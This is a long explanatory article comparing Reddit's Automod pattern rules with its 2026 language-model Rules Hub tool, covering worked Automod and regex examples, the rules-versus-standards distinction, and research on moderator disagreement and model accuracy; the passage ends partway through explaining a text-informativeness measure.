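# What communities lose and gain in transparency when language models replace pattern-matching moderation rules

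## Volunteer moderators and the automatic filters they use

On Reddit, a discussion site made up of communities called subreddits, unpaid volunteers do much of the content moderation, deciding which posts stay up and which come down. The site has over 130 million daily visitors and more than 100,000 communities, according to The Next Web's *Reddit’s new Rules Hub uses AI to enforce moderation by intent* (2026). For over a decade, the volunteers have used automatic filters that search posts for particular words and patterns. They can read, test and correct these filters. In 2026 Reddit began to offer communities a tool that uses a language model to judge whether a post breaks a rule written in ordinary English. The model can at least try to enforce a rule like "be kind", which no list of words captures, but nobody can read the model to find out in advance how it will decide.

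### How a community governs itself

Everything posted on Reddit is subject to the company's sitewide rules, which forbid things like threats and harassment, and to the rules of the community where it is posted. For example, a history forum may require sources, and a support group may forbid jokes. Volunteer moderators set and enforce these community rules. Facebook Groups and Discord, a chat service, also give volunteer moderators wide freedom to set rules.

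Rules differ considerably between communities, even on the same subject. *There Has To Be a Lot That We're Missing* (2023), a study of how Reddit moderators deal with AI-generated content, examined 800 of the most popular subreddits and found that 20% had rules on AI use. The same AI-written story could therefore break a rule in one community and be welcome in another. A single site-wide filter cannot enforce such varied rules, so each community needs its own settings.

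In most communities a new post appears immediately, and any checking happens afterwards. A moderator may happen to read it, a member may report it, or an automatic filter may flag it. Reported and flagged posts go into a review queue, which moderators usually call the "mod queue", where they wait for a moderator to approve or remove them. A removed post no longer appears in the community's listings, but the member who wrote it keeps their account and can normally continue posting. Anyone who thinks a removal was a mistake can write to the moderators and ask them to reconsider.

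All of this is manageable in a community with thirty posts a day, but it becomes difficult with thousands, because posts arrive at all hours and the moderators have jobs and need sleep.

### Automod

Moderators have traditionally used pattern rules, which make the software automatically take a set action when a post meets a condition. The condition may be that the post contains a certain word or web address, or that it matches a regular expression. A regular expression, or regex, is a formula that describes a set of text strings. One short regex can match "free", "freeee" and "fr33", so the moderator does not have to list every spelling. Other conditions concern the account instead of the text. A community that gets a lot of spam might hold back every post from an account that is less than three days old or has little karma, a score based on other people's votes.

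Reddit's tool for pattern rules is AutoModerator, or Automod. Chad Birch, who moderated a large gaming community, wrote it in 2012 as a bot, a program that acts on the site through an account. Moderators who wanted its help gave the bot moderator powers in their community and wrote the rules it should apply. Birch later went to work for Reddit, and in 2015 the company built Automod into the site, where any community could use it without relying on a private bot. Each community's moderators still write their own rules, so two communities using Automod may have almost none in common.

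By 2019 the tool's strengths and limits were familiar. MIT Technology Review's *Reddit’s automoderator is the future of the internet, and deeply imperfect* (2019) credited it with saving time and preventing possible harm to moderators' mental health. A filter that removes abuse spares volunteers from reading it. But humans still had to correct the software's mistakes. The article drew on the experience of Shagun Jhaver, then a doctoral student at Georgia Tech who studied content moderation and had moderated several subreddits for four years.

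### Two kinds of mistake

Moderators have to correct two kinds of filter error. A false positive is an acceptable post that the filter flags, and a false negative is a violating post that it misses. Moderators can usually reduce one by accepting more of the other. Adding words to a blocklist catches more violations but also flags more acceptable posts, and removing words does the reverse.

Precision and recall measure how a filter handles this trade-off. Precision is the share of flagged posts that are violations, and recall is the share of all violations that the filter flags. Suppose a community receives 1,000 posts in a week and 50 of them break a rule. A filter flags 40 posts, of which 30 are violations. Its precision is 30 out of 40, or 75%, and its recall is 30 out of 50, or 60%. The filter has flagged ten acceptable posts and missed twenty violations, which stay up until someone reports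 them.

These measures apply to language models as well as word lists. *LLM-Mod* (2024), an early test of a language model as a moderator, covered 744 posts from nine subreddits. The model correctly passed 92.3% of the acceptable posts but had a poor true-positive rate, another name for recall. Even at that 92.3% rate, it would wrongly flag about 73 of the 950 acceptable posts in the imaginary community above. If it also caught all 50 real violations, its precision would still be only about 41%, so most of its flags would be mistakes.

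Models have improved a lot since that test, so the 92.3% is not a reliable guide to current tools. But where violations are rare, any tool with even a small error rate on ordinary posts will still wrongly flag many members.

### Rules Hub

A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to produce text, including responses to questions and instructions. The text it responds to is called the prompt. When a language model moderates, the prompt contains the community's rule, the post, and usually instructions for the task from the platform or developer. The model's answer determines whether the software acts on the post.

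Reddit used language models to help people write posts under community rules before it used them to enforce those rules. In Reddit's *Q3 25 Earnings Call Transcript* (2025), management told investors that the company was "using AI to interpret subreddit rules" to help more people contribute. Rules Hub, which Reddit announced more widely in early August 2026, uses a language model for enforcement, judging whether a post or comment matches the intent of a community's rule.

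Moderators still write the rules, choose which ones the software enforces, and decide what happens when it finds a violation. Android Authority's *Reddit is letting AI decide when your post breaks the rules* (2026) explains that they can test a rule on older posts before switching it on. Afterwards, they can look through logs of what the system did.

Descriptions of what the logs contain differ. Reddit's announcement, as quoted by the trade site Social Media Today, promises "logs and insights to understand how community rules are performing", which could mean little more than counts of how often each rule fired. Android Authority describes logs that show moderators why the system took an action. The difference matters for transparency because a moderator answering an angry member needs the reason for the action, and a logged reason is useful only if it is the true one.

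Moderators can have the software send a post to the queue, filter it or remove it. If these terms mean the same as in Automod, a post sent to the queue stays visible while it waits for a moderator, a filtered post waits in the queue but is hidden until a moderator approves it, and a removed post comes down without waiting for review. When the software flags a post by mistake, sending it to the queue takes a minute of a moderator's time. Filtering it hides the member's post for some hours, which can be too long for a post about last night's match. If the software removes it, the member may lose the post for good unless they complain or a moderator happens to check the log.

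Social Media Today expects that Rules Hub may bring more false positives as humans step back from direct assessment, though it also reports Reddit's assurance that it will keep a high level of human oversight. Stepping back leaves fewer people to catch wrong flags, so more of them stand, but it does not cause the model to make more mistakes. Human review also does not guarantee an independent judgment. The Next Web mentions a finding by researchers at Wharton, a business school, that people accept AI outputs 80% of the time. The article does not give the setting for that figure. Experienced moderators may well be harder to sway, but a moderator facing two hundred flagged posts after work has good reason to click through them quickly.

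None of the three news accounts gives an error rate from the trial, so precision and recall for Rules Hub remain unknown to outsiders.

### How far the change goes

Reddit first spent some months trying out Rules Hub in over 700 communities. Some of the moderators who took part belonged to the Mod Council Network, through which the company consults moderators. In August 2026 it opened the tool to all newly created communities and planned a wider release later in the year. It is unclear how far that release had progressed by December. The tool is optional, and according to Android Authority, Reddit says it is not ready to replace existing systems in larger or more complicated communities. This limitation is significant because those communities have the most posts to review and often the most elaborate Automod configurations.

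A new community can adopt a language model much more easily than an established one because it has no old configuration to convert and its moderators have no habits to give up. Some of those moderators may therefore never learn to write a pattern rule.

Reddit plans for Rules Hub, Post & Comment Guidance and Safety Filters to eventually take over Automod's enforcement work. Post & Comment Guidance can warn members about a problem while they are still writing, and Safety Filters are detectors that Reddit supplies for things like harassment. Automod is to stay for everything else. The Next Web does not list what that covers, but Automod also does a lot of housekeeping, such as attaching topic labels to posts and leaving standard replies. Reddit has promised to leave existing enforcement alone until it has tested the replacements and proved them in partnership with moderators. It is unclear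 from the August coverage whether moderators will still be able, after that, to have software remove every post that contains an exact word. Without that option, a community could no longer use patterns for its precise rules and would have to trust a language model with those as well as the vague ones.

Moderators who would rather build their own filter will also find it harder to do so. Birch could write Automod as an outsider because Reddit's public API gave outside programs access to the site. Reddit is now restricting new requests for API access and moving developers onto its own platform, with a $1 million programme to help them migrate. The Next Web expects all trusted automation to eventually run inside Reddit's own ecosystem.

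Reddit also makes a fair complaint about the old system. It says in the announcement that newcomers run into "invisible barriers like account age and karma thresholds" and removals that nobody explains clearly. It wants communities to rely less on such conditions over time. How transparent these conditions are depends on who encounters them. A rule that holds back accounts under three days old is clear to the moderator who wrote it, but a newcomer whose first post disappears because of it has no idea why.

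It helps to divide transparency into six properties. A rule is inspectable if a moderator can read it and predict what it will do to a given post. A past decision is traceable if someone can find the exact condition that triggered it. Moderators have control if they can change chosen outcomes without changing others. An explanation is faithful if the stated reason is what actually produced the decision, which is a stricter test than whether it sounds sensible. Members have advance notice if they can know before posting whether a post is allowed. A decision is contestable if the person it affects can challenge it on its actual grounds and get it changed.

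A community can have some of these six without the others, and its moderators can have some that its members lack. When a language model replaces a pattern rule, which of the six change, and for whom?

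## What moderators can see in a pattern rule

Pattern rules are usually considered transparent because moderators directly control what the tool does and can explain the cause of its mistakes to members. *ModSandbox* (Song, Lee and colleagues, 2023), a study of how moderators write Automod rules, gives both reasons, but it also quotes a moderator who sometimes could not work out why Automod had picked out a comment. A rule can be transparent in some ways but not others, so it matters which kind of transparency people mean.

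Moderators may be able to inspect a rule in advance and trace its decisions afterwards, but other members can't see a community's Automod configuration unless the moderators publish it. Moderators often discuss the configuration in private too. On r/unpopularopinion, a forum for views that most people reject, they usually debated rule changes in their own Discord channel, according to *Subreddit R/unpopularopinion* (2019).

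Whether someone can understand a rule depends on whether they have the skill to follow it. For example, a regex can determine how every possible post is handled even if half the moderators on a team can't read it.

Communities can also publish their moderation decisions while keeping their rules private. *Throwaway Accounts and Moderation on Reddit* (2025) used moderation logs collected through a service called publicmodlogs, with entries for 5,685 removed comments and 6,651 removed links. If a public log entry omits the rule condition that triggered the removal, members can see that a comment was removed but not why.

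### An Automod rule, line by line

Suppose a forum about exercise forbids talk of anabolic steroids. One of these is trenbolone, or "tren" to the people who take it. New accounts keep turning up to advertise it, so a moderator writes this rule:

```
type: comment
body (includes): ["tren", "dianabol"]
~body (includes-word): ["drug test", "doping ban"]
author:
    account_age: "< 30 days"
    is_contributor: false
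moderators_exempt: true
action: remove
action_reason: "Matched: '{{match}}'"
```

The rule is written in YAML, a format that lists settings as names and values and uses indentation to group them. The first line limits the rule to comments, so it doesn't apply to a new post containing the same words.

The second line names the field to search, here the comment body, and the text to look for. A comment needs to match only one of the entries. The word in round brackets sets the type of search. `includes` finds the letters anywhere, even inside a longer word, while `includes-word` finds them only as a whole word. If the moderator adds `regex` inside the brackets, Automod treats each entry as a regular expression.

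The tilde at the start of the third line reverses the check, so the rule skips any comment containing "drug test" or "doping ban". The moderator included this exception so that people can discuss sports news, but an advertiser who knew about it could evade the rule by including either phrase in an advertisement.

The lines under `author` require the account to be less than 30 days old and not on the community's list of approved users. Song and colleagues explain that a rule fires only when all of its checks hold. Each extra check therefore makes the rule narrower. The `moderators_exempt` line exempts moderators from the rule. Automod already exempts them from rules that remove content, so the line has no effect here, but it makes the exemption clear to readers who don't know the default.

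The last two lines set what Automod does when the rule matches. The moderator has chosen `remove` over `filter`, so Automod removes the comment without waiting for review. The `action_reason` is a note for the moderation log, and Automod replaces `{{match}}` with the text it found.

A moderator can read these nine lines and tell whether the rule will remove a given comment from a given account. If a ten-day-old account asks where to buy dianabol, the rule removes the comment unless the author is an approved user. It doesn't remove the same question from a three-year-old account.

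### The entrenched habit

A week later, a newcomer writes to the moderators because the comment "My bad habits are too entrenched to change now" has vanished. A moderator finds the removal in the log, with the reason "Matched: 'tren'".

This is enough to find the fault. `includes` searches inside words, so the rule matches the "tren" in "entrenched". It also matches "trend", "strenuous" and, more seriously for a forum about exercise, "strength". For a week the rule has been removing nearly every newcomer's comment that mentions strength. The regulars could not notice because the rule does not apply to their accounts.

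To fix the rule, the moderator changes `includes` to `includes-word` in the second line. The regex equivalent is `\btren\b`, where `\b` marks the edge of a word. The change only narrows the condition, so the moderator can work out its effects without running anything. Comments in which the letters appear only inside longer words will now stay up. Comments with "tren" as a separate word will still come down, and the rule will still not affect comments that contain neither of the listed strings.

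However, the moderator wanted to catch some of the longer words. The new version misses "trenbolone", which the old one caught by accident, and "dianabol4sale". The moderator can add "trenbolone" to the list, and "dianabol4sale" too if it keeps coming up.

The repaired rule still removes some comments by mistake. "Tren" is Spanish for "train", so the rule will remove a newcomer's comment about taking *el tren* to a race in Valencia. The moderator could exempt the phrase "el tren", but would then have to think of "un tren" and "tren nocturno" as well.

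The log entry was useful only because the moderator had written a reason on its last line. Without one, the entry shows that Automod removed the comment, and someone has to search the configuration for the cause. Two of the five moderators whom Song and colleagues interviewed had trouble working out which part of a comment had triggered which rule. One of them gave his rules different reasons to tell them apart in the log. This identifies the rule but not the part of it that fired, and someone has to keep the reasons up to date. Moderators can therefore trace a pattern rule's decision, but how easily depends on the notes they leave for themselves.

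### What follows from matching text

The same comment from the same account gets the same result every time, as long as the facts about the account stay the same. Under the steroid rule, Automod removes a comment when the account is 29 days old but would leave the same comment up if it were posted a day later. The moderator can predict this too, because the threshold is in the rule.

A pattern rule is also easy to test on old posts. A computer can apply it to last month's comments and list exactly which ones it would have caught. If the moderator had done this with the first version of the steroid rule, the list would have been full of comments containing the word "strength".

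Moderators can also see earlier versions of the rules, because Automod's configuration is a page in the community's wiki, the set of pages that moderators can edit, and Reddit keeps its history. If removals jump on a Tuesday, a moderator can compare Tuesday's version with Monday's, see who changed what, and restore the old text. The logs in *Throwaway Accounts and Moderation on Reddit* include 1,751 revisions to wiki pages, though these presumably cover all kinds of wiki pages.

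Restoring or repairing a rule doesn't bring back the comments it has already removed, because Automod applies changes only to new content. In the exercise forum, the newcomer's comment and all the removed comments about strength that nobody complained about stay down until a moderator approves them by hand.

A moderator can predict how an edit will change what one rule does much more easily than whether all the rules together will let a comment through. Suppose the forum has a second rule, written by someone who has since left, that removes comments of under 60 characters from accounts less than two weeks old. The newcomer's account is eight days old. The moderator fixes the steroid rule and invites the newcomer to post the comment again, but the second rule removes it because it is 47 characters long. Each rule is easy to read, but the moderator has to remember that both exist, and an established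 community may have dozens, some with word lists several screens long. The order of the rules can also matter, because Automod checks the rules that can remove something before it checks the others.

### What moderators could not see about their own filters

*Human-Machine Collaboration for Content Regulation* (Jhaver, Birman and colleagues, 2019) is the best-known study of Automod in use. Jhaver and colleagues moderated on Reddit for over a year and interviewed 16 moderators about the tool. They concluded that moderators needed audit tools to help them tune its performance, a shared repository of tools, and a better division of labour between people and software.

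Audit tools are useful even when anyone on the team can open the configuration and read it, because reading a rule only helps with the posts a moderator thinks of. Whoever wrote the steroid rule was thinking about steroid advertisements, and nothing in its text would make a reader think of the word "strength". Song and colleagues report that Jhaver and colleagues suggested showing moderators how many times each rule had fired. Even this count would have exposed the fault, because a rule against two drugs should not fire two hundred times in a week.

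Song and colleagues interviewed five moderators who had configured Automod themselves. Without such tools, the moderators could not estimate what a rule would do before switching it on. Two of them tested rules by logging in with a spare account and posting something that Automod ought to catch. This checks whether the rule works on the examples the moderator has in mind, but it shows little about how the rule will handle the thousands of things other people will write.

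Once a rule was running, wrongly removed posts were harder to find than missed violations. Members can see and report an insult that a filter misses, but they can't see a harmless post that it removes, so moderators may learn of the mistake only if the author complains or someone checks the log. One interviewee said he did not search the log very often. A team can therefore believe a filter is accurate mainly because it doesn't see the filter's mistakes.

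These small interview studies show that the problems arise among people who know the tool, but not how common each problem is. Automod removes enough content for the problems to matter. Song and colleagues cite Reddit figures showing that it removed about 103.6 million items in 2021, or 58.9% of everything that moderators removed.

Many moderators do not write rules. According to Song and colleagues, earlier research had found that only a few moderators actively configured Automod, because it was difficult to learn, although *Think about it like you're a firefighter* (2025), a study of how moderators use the review queue, counts configuring automated tools among their ordinary duties. On r/unpopularopinion, two people were responsible for Automod. The team had tweaked it extensively to enforce new rules, so the other moderators were relying on those two to know what it now did.

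This weakens the claim that moderators can explain what their filters do. Mohanty's *Human-Machine Collaboration for Content Regulation* (2020), a doctoral student's summary of the study by Jhaver and colleagues, notes that moderators valued their control and would be uncomfortable if they could not explain their decisions. A moderator who cannot read YAML or regex is already partly in that position. They can get an exact answer from the colleague who wrote the rule, but only while that colleague is still available.

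### Regex literacy and Discord's filters

The steroid rule is about as readable as pattern rules get. Advertisers respond to such rules by changing the spelling, and a moderator who wants to catch "t.r.3.n" might write this:

```
\bt+[\W_]*r+[\W_]*[e3]+[\W_]*n+\b
```

An Automod regular expression for catching disguised spellings of "tren" matches one or more t's at the start of a word, then r's, then e's or 3's, then n's at the end of a word, with any amount of punctuation or space between these groups. It catches "t r e n" and "trennn", as intended. It also catches a mention of anyone called T. Ren, because it allows the full stop and space between the letters and Automod ignores capitals by default. The expression is fully inspectable because it settles every case and a computer can check any comment against it instantly, but few people would notice the T. Ren match by reading it.

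Discord offers regex filters to the volunteers who run its communities, which it calls servers. On its help page, it describes regex filtering as "advanced and not for the faint of heart" and warns that a badly written expression could stop everyone from sending acceptable messages. For example, in the list of terms `tren|dianabol|`, the stray bar at the end adds an empty alternative, which matches every message because every message contains an empty string.

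Only people with permission to manage the server can edit these filters. Discord recommends checking an expression in an outside tool that uses the same regex dialect as the filters, since there are several. It then advises using an account that does not belong to a moderator to send some messages that the filter should block and some that it should allow. The filters always exempt people who manage the server, so a moderator who tests a rule from their own account will see every message go through.

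What even a simple keyword blocks depends on details that are not in the rule. On Discord, a plain keyword matches only a whole word, and a moderator adds asterisks to match part of one, so "tren" would not block "entrenched" but "\*tren\*" would. Discord's developer documentation, *Auto Moderation*, specifies that a whole word must have whitespace around it. Taken literally, this would let "tren" through when a comma follows it. But an answer on Discord's help page gives a different impression, describing keywords as matching anywhere in a message, "including between words". A moderator cannot tell from the rule whether "tren" with a comma would be blocked, and would have to send a test message to find out.

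Discord also supplies ready-made lists of insults, sexual terms and severe profanity. These lists match words, like other pattern rules, but moderators cannot read them because Discord keeps the words secret to make the lists harder to evade. Moderators who have turned on alerts can still look at a mistakenly blocked message, identify the likely word and exempt it. They gradually learn some of what a list contains this way.

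The same settings menu has a spam filter that uses machine learning, trained on messages users have reported. It has no word list to publish, and Discord describes it as imperfect. Moderators can exempt roles or channels and report mistakes to the company. Discord calls the whole collection AutoMod, so a moderator who says "AutoMod" blocked a message could mean a regex they wrote, a secret list or a statistical model.

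### Testing rules on real posts

Song and colleagues built a tool, ModSandbox, to give moderators a view of their rules' effects that they had lacked. It imports posts from a community and marks in blue the ones that a rule would catch. It also shows what share of all posts the rule catches and highlights which word in a post matched which entry in the rule. To find likely mistakes, it compares the meaning of posts using a machine-learning model that represents sentences as lists of numbers. A post may be a false positive if the rule catches it but it is unlike the moderator's examples, or a false negative if it resembles the examples but the rule misses it. The model is used only to find posts worth checking, and the moderator still writes the rule.

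The researchers tested ModSandbox with 20 moderators, 17 from Reddit and three from Korean Facebook Groups. Half had configured Automod before. All wrote rules for 595 real posts from a computer science careers forum. One task was to catch posts asking whether or how to get a computing job without a relevant degree, and the other was to catch posts related to Covid-19. Ten moderators wrote their rules in a basic system, where they could browse and search the posts, and then revised them in ModSandbox. The other ten used the basic system twice, so that the researchers could separate the effect of the tool from that of a second attempt.

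The degree task shows that moderators can badly misjudge a rule they have just written, even though they can read all of it. Before the first group got ModSandbox, its members' rules caught anywhere from 6 posts to 552, which is 93% of the forum. Afterwards the range was 19 to 275. In the comparison group, six people did not change their rules on the second attempt and said they were already satisfied. One experienced Automod user in that group added a rule to widen his filter, which then caught 467 posts instead of 36.

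Three of the less experienced moderators had trouble with the tool's panel for collecting wrongly handled posts. They could see the mistakes but could not find a pattern that would correct them, and one said "it left me wondering how to apply this". An experienced participant who moderates a busy subreddit wanted to show the tool's results to his fellow moderators when they discussed a rule, which would let people who cannot write Automod rules at least judge what a rule does.

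Pattern rules are not inherently difficult to test on older posts, so the lack of such a test was a gap in Automod itself. Android Authority reports that Rules Hub includes one, which gives moderators a useful tool that the interviewed Automod users lacked.

Song and colleagues also measured whether moderators with the same task caught the same posts. They used Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 when people agree no more than they would by chance and 1 when they agree completely. In the ModSandbox group, agreement rose from 0.61 to 0.73 on the Covid task and from 0.04 to 0.16 on the degree task. In the comparison group, it fell slightly on both. The tool helped, but ten people trying to catch the same kind of question still wrote rules that caught largely different posts.

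Ten moderators could all choose the same bad keyword, so agreement between them doesn't show that their rules are accurate. The researchers did not score the rules for accuracy, because the two people they hired to label the correct posts disagreed with each other too often. For example, one thought that any post about whether a coding bootcamp was useful belonged in the degree task, and the other did not. The moderators' rules may therefore have differed partly because they understood the instruction differently before choosing any keywords.

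## Why "be kind" cannot be written as a pattern

A filter against steroid advertisements can start from the names of steroids, but a filter for "be kind" has no similar list to start from because unkind comments have no distinctive vocabulary. Someone has to decide what counts as unkind when a comment arrives. Legal theorists have long studied the same choice, between laws that settle everything in advance and laws that leave something to the judge.

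### Rules and standards

A speed limit of 30 miles an hour is what legal theorists call a rule, because its content is fixed before anyone drives. A duty to drive at a reasonable speed is a standard, because a court decides afterwards what was reasonable on that road in that weather. *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) distinguishes the two by when their content is decided and treats the level of detail as a separate question. An Automod configuration with 300 banned words is a complicated rule, and "be kind" is a simple standard. If a moderator added two pages of factors to consider when judging kindness, it would still be a standard as long as someone had to weigh them.

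Kaplow argues that rules usually take more work to create, while standards take more work to interpret and apply. "Be kind" takes a moment to write, but then every doubtful comment needs a judgment. With a language model, each judgment takes little work, but part of what "be kind" means is still decided only after the member has written the comment.

Rules cover some conduct their writers had no reason to forbid and miss some they wanted to stop. In moderation, these errors are called false positives and false negatives. *Problems with Rules* (Sunstein, 1995) suggests, as one remedy, letting officials and citizens apply rules less strictly. Moderators already do this. *Collective Intelligence Online* (Abonizio, Goldberg et al., 2026) studied 13 communities on Reddit, Discord and three other platforms, and found that moderators in all of them relaxed the written rules at certain times or in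 certain places. For example, a subreddit that banned self-promotion allowed it on "Promo Fridays".

Most communities mix rules and standards. Leibmann, Weld and colleagues (2025), in *Reddit Rules and Rulers*, collected 67,545 different community rules, using "rule" in the everyday sense that covers both. Their examples include a requirement that posts begin with "ELI5" ("explain like I'm five"), which a regex can check perfectly, and "Be nice!", which no regex can check. "No insults" would fall in between, since it is narrower than "Be nice!" but someone still has to decide what an insult is.

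Leibmann and colleagues studied 5,225 English-language subreddits from 2018 to 2023 and found that, on average, about 72% had a rule about respect for others at any given time. These rules include bans on harassment and hate speech, so the share with a norm as open-ended as "be kind" is probably smaller.

Van Koevering, Liu and Kleinberg (2026), in *The Bureaucratization of the Internet*, studied rules from 2,281 subreddits between 2011 and 2023. Harassment and civility was the second most common of their named categories, after off-topic and low-effort posts, and the second least often changed. They take this stability as a sign that communities widely share basic etiquette. But moderators may also seldom rewrite these rules because they can change what the rules forbid without changing the wording. "Don't be a dick", a rule in the dataset, could stay on a page for ten years while its meaning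 changed considerably.

### Five comments and a word list

Suppose the exercise forum adopts the rule "be kind", and a moderator tries to enforce it by having Automod flag any comment that contains "idiot", "moron", "pathetic" or "terrible". Users then post five comments.

| Comment | Situation | What a moderator would probably do | Word list |
|---|---|---|---|
| "You're an idiot. Give up." | A stranger replies to a beginner's video | Remove it | Flags it |
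| "You're an idiot. Give up." | An old friend replies to news of a fourth marathon in a month | Leave it up | Flags it |
| "How sweet that you tried. Perhaps walking is more your level." | A stranger replies to the beginner | Remove it | Misses it |
| "Someone just sent me 'You're an idiot. Give up.' Can a moderator help?" | The beginner reports abuse | Leave it up | Flags it |
| "Your form is terrible. Use less weight or you'll hurt your back." | An experienced lifter replies to the beginner | Leave it up | Flags it |

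The list handles only the stranger's insult correctly, for a precision of 25% and a recall of 50%. These comments are deliberately difficult, so the percentages don't indicate how well a word list would do in ordinary use, but the comments help show which mistakes a moderator could fix.

A longer list helps when the problem is a missing word. If the next stranger writes "imbecile" or "id1ot", the moderator can add it. The moderator can also fairly easily keep the blunt correction from being caught by replacing "terrible" with "terrible person". The list will then ignore comments about lifting technique, but it will also miss "you're terrible".

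The beginner's report is harder to protect. An exception for text in quotation marks would cover it, but people often quote without using them, and the exception would be as easy to exploit as the ones in the steroid rule. MIT Technology Review gives the example of 2016 posts discussing Donald Trump's comment about grabbing a woman's genitals. A word filter would flag these posts for the offensive language they were discussing, and the people who wrote them would have to ask moderators to reinstate them.

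The condescending comment contains no word that a moderator could sensibly ban. Blocking "how sweet" would also catch people congratulating each other, and blocking the whole sentence would miss condescending comments that are worded differently. The comment is unkind because it suggests that the beginner isn't up to the sport, and people can suggest that in too many ways to list.

The stranger's insult and the friend's joke are identical comments, so any filter that looks only at the text must treat them the same way, whether it is a list of patterns or a capable language model. Automod can also check facts about the account, but both authors might have ten-year-old accounts with plenty of karma. To tell the comments apart, a moderator needs to know that two of these people are friends.

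### Vagueness, context and values

"Be kind" is hard to apply for three reasons that often occur together but need different remedies.

One reason is that "kind" is a vague word, so even someone who knows all the facts may be unsure whether it applies in borderline cases. "Your form needs work" is fine and "Your form is a disgrace" probably isn't, but there is no exact point between them at which criticism becomes unkind. Moderators can deal with this by choosing a line, such as allowing criticism of the lift but not of the lifter. The line will be in the wrong place for some comments, but everyone can see where it is.

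Dependence on context is different because more facts can settle the question. Abonizio and colleagues found that moderators regularly looked beyond a comment to the thread, the commenter's history, the community's norms and what was happening on the platform at the time. In a community about gender and identity, a member's long personal story included the phrase "I'm a real woman". The phrase could have been about the member's own identity or a jab at trans women. The member's profile showed activity in anti-trans communities, so the moderators removed the comment.

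In another subreddit, a senior moderator removed "snitches get stitches" from a heated thread. The commenter clearly didn't intend to start violence, but the moderator remembered that the phrase had set off fights before. On a Discord server about UFOs, members could call each other names for hours in a channel set aside for conflicts, though moderators still removed racist slurs and bullying. A filter could exempt that channel, but it could not account for what a phrase had led to before unless someone had recorded it.

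People may also disagree about values. One member of the exercise forum might think a blunt warning about a back injury is the kindest reply. Another might accept that the warning prevents injuries but think making beginners feel welcome matters more. They can agree on the facts and still want different comments removed.

Some people reject the norm itself. In *Taming Toxic Talk* (2026), researchers had chatbots talk with people who had posted toxic comments and encourage them to be more civil. One participant thought the bot existed to enforce "namby-pamby speech patterns that won't offend a hypothetical hysteric". A sharper definition of kindness or more information about the thread would not win this person over. Someone with authority over the community has to decide whether to enforce the norm, and some members will still think the decision is wrong.

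It can be hard to tell from outside which of these problems moderators have. Abonizio and colleagues saw pairs of moderators reach different conclusions from the same evidence, depending on their standing in the community. Missing context can't explain that difference. The moderators may have drawn the line in different places or cared about different things, or one may have felt freer to act.

### How often moderators overrule each other

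*The Gray Area* (Alipour, Phadke and colleagues, 2026) measures disagreement in five years of public moderation logs from 24 subreddits. The logs cover about 4.3 million approvals and removals by 783 human moderators and 67 accounts that the study classed as bots. The study leaves out everything after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, in case language models had begun to affect moderation.

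A case counted as disputed if at least two moderators, human or automated, took opposite actions on the same comment. For example, Automod might remove a comment, one moderator might restore it, and another might remove it again. The researchers treated the last action as the correct result.

Disputed cases accounted for 13.54% of the actions, which the paper describes as one case in seven. The share of comments must be lower because every disputed comment has at least two actions, so the 578,251 actions in disputed cases can involve at most about 289,000 comments, or 8% of the 3.7 million in the data. Most comments on Reddit never enter a moderation log, because nobody acts on them.

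Many of these disputes have little to do with what kindness means. About 46% involved a bot, and usually the bot removed a comment and a human restored it. Alipour and colleagues report that 87% of disputes started with a bot and ended with a human. This presumably refers only to disputes involving a bot, since they also found that more than half of all disputes involved only humans.

Some of the bots' mistakes are familiar. A filter enforcing a ban on transgender topics removed a comment because the word "entrenched" contains "tren". Another removed a self-described "europoor"'s joke about keeping some body fat until spring, because "europoor" was on a list meant to catch racism. A moderator who restores either comment is correcting a bad filter's mistake and may not disagree with any colleague.

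Disputes between humans are more relevant to "be kind", but they can be routine too. Moderators sometimes remove every comment in a thread while they review it, then restore most of them. Reviews of whole threads accounted for almost 40% of the comments in the log. One in seven is therefore a poor estimate of how often moderators disagree about a norm, and the true rate could be much lower.

The reasons in the log give a better idea of which cases are difficult. Only 594,000 of the 3.7 million comments had a reason that the researchers could interpret. Among these, trolling made up almost 10% of disputed cases but only 5% of undisputed ones. Hate speech, harassment and brigading, in which a group from one community descends on another, also made up larger shares of the disputed cases. Formatting problems made up a larger share of the undisputed cases, at almost 11%. One would expect this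 from the difference between rules and standards, since a moderator has to guess at someone's intentions to identify trolling but not to check whether a title is too long.

A removal can be wrong even if no moderator reverses it. In political communities, filters removed comments for words like "idiot" even when commenters were describing themselves, as when someone wrote about scrolling through comments "like an idiot". Moderators there rarely reversed these removals. They may have approved of the strict filter, or they may never have checked what it removed.

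All 24 communities had chosen to publish their logs, and most were political or controversial, including r/conspiracy and r/socialism. A knitting forum could easily have fewer disputes.

### Six language models on the same cases

Alipour and colleagues then tested whether language models could predict the moderators' final decisions. They took 1,000 cases from each subreddit, half of them disputed, with equal numbers of approvals and removals in each half. They gave six models each comment along with its community's name, description and rules, and asked whether to approve or remove the comment. The models did not get the thread or the author's history, which the moderators studied by Abonizio and colleagues regularly used.

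The scores are macro-F1, the average of the F1 score for approvals and the F1 score for removals. An F1 score combines precision and recall into a number between 0 and 1. Random guessing would score about 0.5 on a set with equal numbers of approvals and removals.

| Model | Only humans, undisputed | Only humans, disputed | Bot involved, undisputed | Bot involved, disputed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Mini | 0.59 | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.56 |
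| Gemini Flash | 0.60 | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.60 |
| Llama 70B | 0.61 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.59 |
| Llama 8B | 0.60 | 0.39 | 0.38 | 0.56 |
| Qwen 32B | 0.58 | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.56 |
| Qwen 7B | 0.60 | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.57 |

All six models did worse when human moderators had disagreed. They did almost as well on disputes involving a bot as on undisputed human decisions, probably because a model can classify "entrenched" as harmless as easily as a person can. Their scores on undisputed bot decisions were low, which may be partly due to uncorrected mistakes. If Automod wrongly removes a comment and nobody notices, a model that correctly approves the comment is marked wrong.

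Even on undisputed human decisions, the best score was only 0.61. The models had trouble predicting the logged decisions in general, and disputes made this worse. Some of the decisions probably depended on things outside the comment, so the test doesn't show how well the models understood civility.

The researchers also measured how much the text of a comment helps to predict its fate. They trained RoBERTa, an older and much smaller language model, on four-fifths of the cases at a time and tested it on the rest. For each comment they calculated

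PVI = log₂ p(outcome given the text) − log₂ p(outcome without the text)

where PVI stands for pointwise V-information and "outcome" means the final decision that moderators actually made. Without the text, the probability is about 50%, because the sample has equal numbers of approvals and removals. If reading the comment raises the probability of the actual outcome to 80%, the PVI is about 0.68. If it lowers the probability to 10%, the PVI is about −2.32, which means that the text was misleading.

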